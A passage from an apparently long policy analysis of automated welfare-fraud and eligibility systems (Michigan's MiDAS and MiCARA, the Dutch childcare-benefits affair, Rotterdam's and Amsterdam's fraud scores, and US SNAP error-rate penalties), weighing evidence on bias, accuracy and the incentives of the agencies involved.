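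So the rules were mostly to blame, but automation made them much more dangerous. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised Michigan on the project, complained that the agency's staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants, and recommended changing that culture. In hindsight, the staff's reluctance was a useful safeguard that the software lacked. CSG also suggested that an examiner review each of the system's recommendations and that the agency make clear to claimants that they had to answer the questionnaire, but the agency did neither.

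*The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) calls MiDAS a "crude algorithm" and fairly objects that critics of government AI keep returning to it instead of studying a wider range of tools. Neither MiDAS nor Robodebt used a modern learned model, so they are weak evidence of how well one would detect fraud. But crude rules are still common in benefit systems, and an agency can combine a much better model with the same rules about deadlines and failure to respond.

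### Wrongful denials in 2026

Michigan's unemployment agency faced a second class action over its conduct during the pandemic. It had ordered people to repay benefits and, as in Bauserman, started collecting before it decided whether their protests or appeals were valid or on time. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a proposed $55 million fund for those affected.

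Errors in eligibility systems can also stop people from getting help. US states use complex computer systems to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that these systems have a history of errors and are now struggling with the many changes required by a new federal law.

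Marie Noon, an interviewee from Brighton, Michigan, was eligible for Medicaid, but the state denied her coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system. It took her months to get the decision reversed. She wanted to give up several times, even though she is a former bank manager who describes herself as "tech-savvy".

Noon's case doesn't show how common such errors are, and a wrongful denial differs from a false debt because the state takes no money from anyone. But she faced much the same burden, since the state acted on its computer's mistake and left her to prove it wrong. When people give up sooner than she did, the state may never record their denials as errors.

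Official statistics can hide wrongful denials too. The same federal law will make states pay part of the cost of food benefits, depending on how often they get payments wrong. That measure does not count wrongful denials as errors, according to an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, cited in States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

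## Can careful design make a welfare-fraud score fair?

A carefully designed learned model might improve on the crude rules that Robodebt and MiDAS applied. Dutch authorities have tried several learned models, in efforts ranging from one that became a national scandal to an unusually careful experiment in Amsterdam.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair had several causes

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. During the 2010s it wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An algorithm did only part of the damage, although many summaries blame it. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the algorithm "a leading role", but the newsroom had written in an earlier explainer that the extent of its role was unclear,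 which is the safer wording.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax office used a "risk classification model" to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and a civil servant then examined the risky ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the office's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory (*Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*). It fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker.

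The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face extra checks or enforcement (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). That figure covers the tax office's whole approach to fraud, of which the model was one part.

BTW Media stresses in its summary of the official findings that selection by the model was not a final decision. Officials decided what happened next, and they also found targets without the model. They investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and stopped payments before finishing their enquiries. They often recorded that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary payment plan.

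The debts were so large because of how the tax office read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a mother received €10,000 and could prove all but €200 of her own contribution, the tax office would demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The head of the Data Protection Authority called the court's rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

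A parent officials picked because of an anonymous tip would have faced the same €10,000 bill. If parents had owed only the amount in doubt, immigrant families would still have received more than their share of paperwork under a biased model, but far fewer of them would have been ruined.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 as harmed, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Those recognised received an average of about €40,400 and at least €30,000 each. The total includes parents harmed by any part of the process, so it can't be used to work out how many the model selected. It may also be somewhat too high. In July 2026 the ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledged questions in parliament about press reports of possible overcompensation.

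### What reporters found inside Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it used a machine-learning score, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help decide whom to investigate. It checked roughly 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some had to send in bank statements, and others had investigators in their homes counting toothbrushes to see who lived there.

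The city gave Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED the model, and accidentally included the training data in the source code of some charts. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, the length of a person's last relationship and 20 measures of how well they spoke Dutch. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine yes-or-no questions.

Fifty-four inputs came from caseworkers' subjective judgements, some of them written comments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) explains that the software turned any written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results".

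To see what drove the scores, the reporters changed one or more facts about the people in the training data and ran the model again.

| Comparison | How much more likely to score as high risk |
|---|---|
| Women and men, otherwise identical | 1.25 times |
| Poor and good Dutch, otherwise identical | 2.2 times |
| People with and without financial problems | More than 2 times |
| A migrant mother and a single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

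Small differences between people added up in the ranking. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th on a list where the riskiest person ranked 30,000th. Changing his sex to female raised the rank by 4,542 places. Having two children added 2,134 places, the end of a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. With all these changes, the profile was of a single mother who ranked about 28,700th, past the 27,000 mark where people became likely targets for investigation.

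The training data gave good reason to distrust this ranking. It covered 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated, some at random and others because of tips or campaigns aimed at one group. About half had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880, yet being young raised the score more than anything else. The label also combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes, so if people with poor Dutch misunderstood a form, the model could learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of fraud.

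Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that found something, the city would have caught about 32 rule-breakers per 100 people checked, instead of 21. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at another of the city's accuracy measures and called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, but about 68 of those 100 people would still have gone through an investigation that found nothing.

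The reporters showed who came under suspicion, but they could not check whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants, because the city withheld investigation results broken down by group.

Rotterdam did not dispute much of this. Pulitzer Center reports that the city paused the model in 2021 after external auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some inputs risked bias. The city told the reporters that it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests and had changed the inputs four times before giving up. It also defended checking people at all, fairly pointing out that the longer an overpayment goes unnoticed, the more the resident has to pay back.

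### Similar complaints in France, Sweden, Denmark and Britain

In France, campaigners went to court over the family-benefits agency's score, which they say discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities. The agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias.

Journalists reported in 2024 that Sweden's social insurance agency was disproportionately flagging women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners among those claiming a benefit for parents of sick children. The agency replied that its system complied with Swedish law. The same year, Amnesty objected to a Danish model used to find claimants with strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The Danish benefits agency denied that its methods amounted to the "social scoring" that EU law bans.

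Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested its own fraud model for advance payments of Universal Credit. Documents released in 2024 showed unequal results by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because an official makes the final decision. The official's review gives claimants some protection against a wrongful refusal, but it doesn't help those who wait weeks for money while the official checks.

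### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam had used the "fraudescorekaart", a crude scoring spreadsheet that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. In 2019 the city began designing a replacement meant to avoid the old mistakes. A Dutch court struck down SyRI, a national fraud-detection system, while the work was under way.

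The new model, Smart Check, would take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which a caseworker decides which ones to send to investigators. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

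Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and set the threshold for a flag at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model could not refuse anyone a benefit. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checks the flag, another investigates and a third decides.

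The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients, did not. Its feedback led the city to drop age and several other inputs. The council still asked the city in March 2022 to stop altogether, arguing that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

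### Choosing what to equalise

Amsterdam had to choose a definition of fairness, and the four candidates that Lighthouse Reports calculated for the first model did not agree.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

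The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The identity that explains the COMPAS dispute applies here too. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in this test were worth investigating. Because these rates differ, no imperfect model could have equalised all the measures.

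The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. That aim is sensible, but achieving it can still leave applicants who did nothing wrong more likely to be investigated in one group than in another. Suppose the city had succeeded and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. Only about 40% of the non-Dutch applications were free of problems, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones, so a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 37% chance of being investigated, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

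### The model's first test, and the repair

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so the test was in effect a shadow run. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

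The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is rarer. They were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To repair the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contains 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. The data scientists can count each of the 60 non-Western applicants worth investigating as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases, so that each set adds up to 50. For the Western applicants, they count each of the 40 worth investigating as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83. Nationality is then unrelated to the outcome in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to favour inputs that act as proxies for nationality.

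On the shadow-run data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants nearly the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents, so it did not know about that gap.

### What happened in the live pilot

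The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs.

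| Stage | Who faced more wrongful flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men, people without Dutch or Western nationality |
| Reweighted model, on the same test data | Men, parents; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account of Smart Check. It says the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because it uses counts that city staff produced for it, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. If the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, as Lighthouse's reporters say, neither account rests on a clean comparison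 of the two methods.

A badly chosen threshold probably explains much of the poor performance. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If a model learns from an even split, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 times the average odds. If 7% of new applications deserve a closer look, the same evidence raises an applicant's chance of deserving one only from 7% to about 9%, so the city would be investigating people who are only slightly more likely than average to need it. A higher threshold could have fixed this fairly easily.

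The reversal in bias is harder to explain. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the test data, so that a correction fitted to the old group overcorrected for the new one. The reversal may also have been due to chance. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men, or 22% more women than men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. With 500 wrongful flags, a 22% difference would be much less likely to arise by chance. The platform may therefore be right to use the word "inconclusive" about the cause, even though the measured gap was real.

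### Why the city stopped, and whether it was right to

The project manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months to improve it. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found enormous bias very difficult to justify. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

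The safeguards arguably worked. Amsterdam measured the right things, ran a limited trial and stopped before the model could affect many people, whereas Rotterdam ran its score for four years. De Koning said Amsterdam had always meant to test whether the model would work, without assuming that it would. That attitude is a large part of why the damage was small.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on the project, thinks no amount of testing could have saved it. Even if a model treats migrants fairly as a group, he argued, it might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing for this is a serious practical problem because the groups quickly become small. Two sexes, two nationality groups, parents and non-parents, and three age bands make 24 combinations. With 1,600 applications, each combination has an average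 of 67, with too few wrongful flags to measure anything reliably.

But the same objection applies to caseworkers. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

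Both sides claim too much from one pilot. It tested a single model with a badly set threshold, so it cannot show that a fair fraud score is impossible. But the city had reason to stop regardless of fairness, because Smart Check was meant to bother fewer people and find more problems, and it did neither. The city could have learned this by trying the reweighted model on a few months of new applications without acting on its flags.

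Some recipients would object even to an accurate and fair score. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI. De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it.

### Where these systems stand in 2026

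The Dutch register now lists Smart Check as "Out of use", although the entry still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. Bodaar says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Rotterdam was still working on a replacement for its model when the reporters published their findings in 2023. Sweden's agency stopped using its model in 2025 while the country's data protection authority was inspecting it.

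In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews welfare-fraud scores for public bodies, would allow their use under strict conditions. Its *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* advises cities to justify each input separately, avoid models too complex to explain, and investigate some randomly chosen people alongside those the score selects. The random checks mean investigating people whom nobody suspects, but they are the only way for a city to learn how often it would have found a problem without the score.

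## Why did agencies adopt these tools and keep them?

Amsterdam gave up its model within months, but most of the other agencies kept theirs for years, often after being warned. Their reasons were fairly ordinary and mostly financial.

### Savings in the budget before the system existed

The Australian government adopted Robodebt to improve its budget. In May 2015 it announced the measure and counted on savings of more than A$1 billion. Nobody could yet have measured how often the automated online version would be wrong, because it did not start until the middle of 2016. Once the budget included the savings, anyone who wanted to stop the scheme also had to find that money somewhere else.

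The Royal Commission found that officials had legal warnings from the beginning. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income, but the proposal to Cabinet indicated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the benefit appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal could have led to a public ruling binding on other cases, but the agency did not appeal and went on using averages. An outside law firm reached the same view as Carney in draft advice in 2018, which officials never asked it to finish.

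The timing helps explain this. Ministers could claim the savings in 2015, while most of the refunds and compensation came due years later.

### Penalties that paid for the agency

Michigan's unemployment agency had a more direct financial interest in finding fraud. When it recovered an ordinary overpayment, the money went back to the fund that pays benefits. A fraud finding through MiDAS added a penalty of four times the overpayment, and most of that penalty went into a separate fund that the agency could use for its own operations. Press reports at the time said the penalty money had grown from about $3 million to $69 million in just over a year.

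An agency that earns money from each accusation has less reason to ask why accusations have suddenly become common. This incentive does not prove that officials meant to accuse innocent people, and they switched off the automatic findings within two years.

### Too few staff to check by hand

Software can look unavoidable when an agency doesn't have enough staff. The clearest current example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps about 37 million Americans buy groceries. States run the programme, and the federal government has paid half of their administrative costs. A 2025 tax and spending law cut its share to a quarter from October 2026.

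Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) describe the effects in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, written for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a progressive think tank that opposes the law. Ohio replaced only $12.5 million of the estimated $38 million that its counties would lose. Adding staff is also slow because a new eligibility worker often needs a year or more to master the rules.

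The same law made the work harder by adding work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), states are giving some of these tasks to AI instead of staff. That may be sensible if the AI works, but a state that has already lost the staff who could do the tasks by hand will find it much harder to switch the AI off.

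### Software that the agency could not explain

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would get. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios that thousands of people lost hours and that the state had never projected how large the cuts would be. More than a year and a half passed before anyone on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked, and De Liban ended up working it out himself.

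Trade secrets can make such ignorance permanent. Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from SAS, an analytics company that kept its formulas secret, so teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers proceed with their claim that this denied them due process.

A record of mistakes doesn't necessarily put a vendor out of business either. Deloitte ran systems that wrongly denied Medicaid to disabled people, as Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Deloitte, Gainwell Technologies and Anthropic are now among several companies offering states AI software to reduce SNAP errors, according to Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families*.

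### Why the errors stayed out of sight

Agencies tend to count what a tool catches. A debt looks like a saving as soon as the agency sends the letter. If the debt turns out to be false, the correction comes much later, often under a different minister.

Officials also face very different consequences for false negatives and false positives. If a hotline worker screens out a report and the child is later killed, the case will probably be in the news and the worker may lose their job. If the worker sends an investigator to a family that did nothing wrong, the family suffers most of the harm and hardly anyone else hears about it. An official who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore accept many false positives to avoid one false negative, even when that does more harm overall.

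Appeals don't correct for this, because so few people appeal. When Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70% of them. An agency that took silence as agreement would have counted those reversed findings as correct. In Australia, even when people did appeal, the public rarely saw the outcome, because the tribunal did not normally publish its first-level decisions.

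So it usually took someone with the power to demand records, or a good deal of persistence, to expose a failure.

| System | In use | Who exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Claimants' lawyers in a test case, then a Royal Commission |
| MiDAS automatic fraud findings | 2013–2015 | Agency staff, then claimants' lawsuits |
| Dutch childcare-benefit checks | 2010s | Parents' lawyers, journalists and members of parliament |
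| Chicago's "heat list" | 2013–2019 | Outside evaluators, then the city's inspector general |
| Los Angeles' LASER list | 2011–2019 | The police department's inspector general |
| Rotterdam's welfare score | 2017–2021 | External auditors, then journalists |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | A few months in 2023 | The city's own tests |

Amsterdam found its problem fastest because it had planned to look for one. Michigan's own staff also warned about MiDAS, but by then the state had already used it to accuse tens of thousands of people.

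### A new price on mistakes in food aid

American states are now buying AI tools under similar financial pressure. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. A 2025 law requires states with too many payment errors to pay a share from October 2027, although Congress may soon delay this. The error rate is the total value of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits paid. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) put the national rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments.

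The table gives the bands from Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) and what each would cost a state that pays out $3 billion in benefits a year, roughly Michigan's total.

| Error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost on $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $150 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $300 million |
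| 10% or more | 15% | $450 million |

Michigan's error rate in 2025 was 9.89%, which was 0.11 percentage points below the top band. About $3.3 million more in wrong payments would put the state in that band and raise its bill by $150 million.

Michigan would avoid that in the first year. States can choose between their 2025 and 2026 error rates for the first payment, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026), so Michigan would pay no more than 10%. It could face the higher charge a year later, when only the 2026 rate counts.

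A state can also cross a threshold by chance, because reviewers check only a small sample of cases. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) found that the average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 percentage points. If Michigan's true rate stayed at 9.89% and its standard error were about average, it would have a 46% chance of measuring 10% or more. Older federal penalties allowed for this uncertainty by using the bottom of the likely range, but the new bands use the single best estimate.

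The noise also makes it hard to tell whether a tool works. With a standard error of 1.1 points in each year, the change from one year to the next has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The official rate could easily rise even if a tool cut actual errors by half a point, or fall even if the tool did nothing.

Vendors have seen a chance to win business. SAS promotes its SNAP software by quoting one of its own employees, who says a "nice-to-have" has become a "must-have". The employee had spent three months visiting dozens of states to discuss the looming budget crisis. Garcia quotes the chief executive of Maximus, a government contractor, telling investors he was "cautiously optimistic" that the urgency around SNAP would bring in business.

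### Michigan's case reader

Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies before the state approves a case (Blake, 2026, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). It runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. A separate tool reads documents such as pay stubs and enters the information for staff to check.

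David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the department could previously review only a small number of cases by hand, States Newsroom reported. With the case reader, he said, it would now be able to "scan every single case in a perfect environment". The tool had already done 17,500 reviews in three months.

Knezek also said the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake compares that with all 17,500 reviews, which would be less than $9 per case. But Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that the errors came from about 1,500 case reads, or $100 each, which makes the tool look about twelve times as productive.

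Either way, $150,000 is small compared with Michigan's wrong payments, which total almost $300 million a year at an error rate of 9.89% on $3 billion. Even if every flag was right, each error would otherwise have recurred monthly for a year, and the tool kept up the same pace, it would prevent only about $7 million in errors annually and lower the rate by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. That could keep Michigan under 10%, but would leave it well above 8%. The tool may do better as it covers more cases.

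The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that has nothing wrong with it. Without that rate, the $150,000 measures only what the software flagged as potential errors, and a tool that flagged more cases at random would also report more of them.

Knezek told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud". That description is worrying because most payment errors are honest mistakes. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that state agencies were responsible for more than half of the money overpaid in 2023. MiDAS caused harm by treating mismatches in the records as fraud.

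In July 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch asked the department for its records on the tool. ACLU of Michigan (2026) complained that there had been little public discussion before the state began using AI on benefits that over 1.4 million residents relied on. Phil Mayer, one of its lawyers, told Michigan Public he wanted evidence that the tool worked, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English. He also asked whether the state had obtained federal approval, and he worried about using AI where the state has an incentive to deny benefits wrongly.

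The department responds that staff remain responsible for every decision and use the tool only to flag discrepancies. It also says that it does not process cases with public-facing generative AI and that applicants are told it may verify their information through data matching. The staff's role is a real difference from MiDAS, which could make a fraud finding with nobody involved. But the department's response doesn't address Mayer's question about accuracy, and telling applicants about data matching doesn't inform them that an AI system will read their case.

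MiCARA is also only part of what Michigan is buying. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a free-market news outlet, obtained a breakdown of the state's spending for its article *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. The spending includes $12 million for computer systems, $10 million for staff and overtime, $6 million for the consultancy McKinsey and $5 million for an advertising campaign. If the error rate falls, it will be difficult to tell which of these was responsible.

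### Nevada, West Virginia and Florida

Other states are spending far less on AI than Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate they could lose in the first year.

| State | Error rate, 2025 | Potential first-year cost | Spending on AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 6.22% | $50 million | About $1 million |
| West Virginia | 6.69% | $30 million | Nearly $900,000 |
| Florida | 12.97% | $900 million | $4 million |

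With numbers like these, a state could rationally buy a tool it thinks will probably fail. If Nevada's software had only a 5% chance of getting the state below 6% for one year, the expected saving would be $2.5 million, more than twice the price. The calculation leaves out any harm to families the tool wrongly flags, because the state doesn't pay for that.

Nevada bought software from SAS that scores potential errors across the state's caseload by risk, so that staff can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. Blake reports SAS's claim that the tool helped staff identify $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada pays out roughly $1 billion a year in benefits, so if that pace continued and every overpayment counted toward the error rate, the rate would fall by about 0.16 points, less than the 0.22 points the state needs. Nevada says the system has not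 led to any wrongful denials or delays. That is reassuring if the state has checked the cases of people who lost benefits after a flag, but otherwise it may mean only that nobody has complained.

West Virginia bought the same software and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. That is too late to make much difference to the state's first two years of payments, which depend on cases from before October 2026.

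Florida's legislature added its $4 million at the last minute. Garcia reports that the money is for a vendor that can use machine learning to review eligibility decisions and get the error rate below 6%. The five sentences of instructions don't make clear whether the software would only flag cases for staff or could decide some by itself. The state's welfare agency had also requested nearly $50 million to modernise the ageing computer system that processes applications, but legislative leaders cut that from the final budget. A tool that finds mistakes costs much less than a new system that makes fewer of them, but without the new system Florida may have to keep paying for the tool.

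In August, seven members of Congress from Florida wrote that they understood the urgency but were concerned about spending the money on "new and relatively unproven technology". Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) goes further and calls the states' systems untested.

Florida also has reason to complain about how the law delays payments. States with error rates of about 13.3% or higher get extra time before they have to pay. Florida lost that extra time by lowering its rate from just over 15% in 2024 to 12.97%, while Alaska kept it with a rate of 23%.

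### What the error rate leaves out

If a state wrongly rejects a family that qualifies for SNAP, the mistake does not count towards the state's error rate. The federal government measures wrongful denials separately, but Bergh and Rosenbaum note that these carry no comparable penalty.

Suppose a family should get $300 a month. If the state pays $380, the extra $80 counts as an error. If the state pays nothing because a form went missing, the family loses $300, but this doesn't count as an error. A state in the 10% band also saves its $30 share of the benefit.

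The effect on the overall rate can be much larger. For example, a state might pay 1,000 households $300 a month each, with $30,000 of that $300,000 paid in error. Its error rate is 10%, so it owes 15% of the benefits, or $45,000. Of those households, 200 have irregular wages or other complications and account for $18,000 of the errors. If the state demands so many documents that all 200 drop out, it will have $12,000 in errors on $240,000 of benefits. Its error rate falls to 5% and it owes nothing, even if most of the households that dropped out were entitled to help.

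An AI tool could produce this result without itself denying anyone benefits. The tool flags a case, a worker asks for another pay stub, and the family loses its benefits if the document doesn't arrive in time. The official error rate improves, and the worker still makes the decision, as the department promised.

States can reduce SNAP enrollment without AI. Arizona, which had recently laid off hundreds of eligibility workers, demanded much more paperwork after the law passed. Some applicants said they had to get a signed statement from someone confirming that no one else lived in their home. The number of people on SNAP in Arizona fell by more than half in ten months. The state has since dropped its strictest requirement. *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer* (Rahman, 2026) links Michigan's drop of 167,000 people to new work rules and paperwork. Nothing published so far ties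 that drop to MiCARA.

Lawmakers have responded to the pressure too. CBPP's *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026) counts roughly 100 bills in 35 states that responded to the law's SNAP changes, many of which could make it harder for eligible families to get help. Some states have cheated outright in the past, misreporting cases to lower their rates, according to the data site *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*

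The measure also leaves out small errors. In fiscal year 2026, errors of $58 a month or less did not normally count, under USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). *Is This Working?*, by Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues, therefore advises states to train their models on errors above the threshold. That is good advice for lowering the rate, but a model trained this way is not trained to find a family underpaid by $40 a month, which adds up to $480 a year. The guide also recommends tracking denials and how often people lose benefits and soon return, which would at least show a state whether it was achieving its accuracy in ways that hurt eligible families.

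### Whether to keep the penalty

Supporters of the law reasonably argue that a state should bear some of the cost of its own mistakes. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, written with Romina Boccia for the libertarian Cato Institute, urges Congress not to let high-error states keep billing federal taxpayers. States can improve. New Jersey cut its payment error rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year, a drop too large to be explained by sampling. But the law can explain little of the drop, because more than three-quarters of the year had passed before it was enacted.

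On 6 December 2026, leaders of Congress's agriculture committees from both parties released a farm bill that would delay the payments until fiscal year 2030. Republicans had offered a one-year delay and moved to two years after the November midterm elections, as Higham (2026) reports in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. The bill is not yet law, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, opposes the delay, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026).

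Extra time would be useful. Elaine Waxman of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, points out in Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026) that many states run decades-old computer systems and that new technology takes time to introduce. States could use the two years to find out how often their tools flag families by mistake. But the reported deal changes when states start paying, not what counts as an error, so a state would still have no financial reason to look for the people it wrongly turned away.

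## Why did human review miss so many errors?

Agencies that use these tools, including Michigan's health department and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, nearly always promise that a person makes the final decision. This helps only if the person can tell when the software is wrong and acts on it. Allegheny County's hotline staff often did, but Michigan's unemployment investigators signed roughly 10,000 computer-generated fraud findings that the state later reversed.

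### Judges used the scores when it suited them

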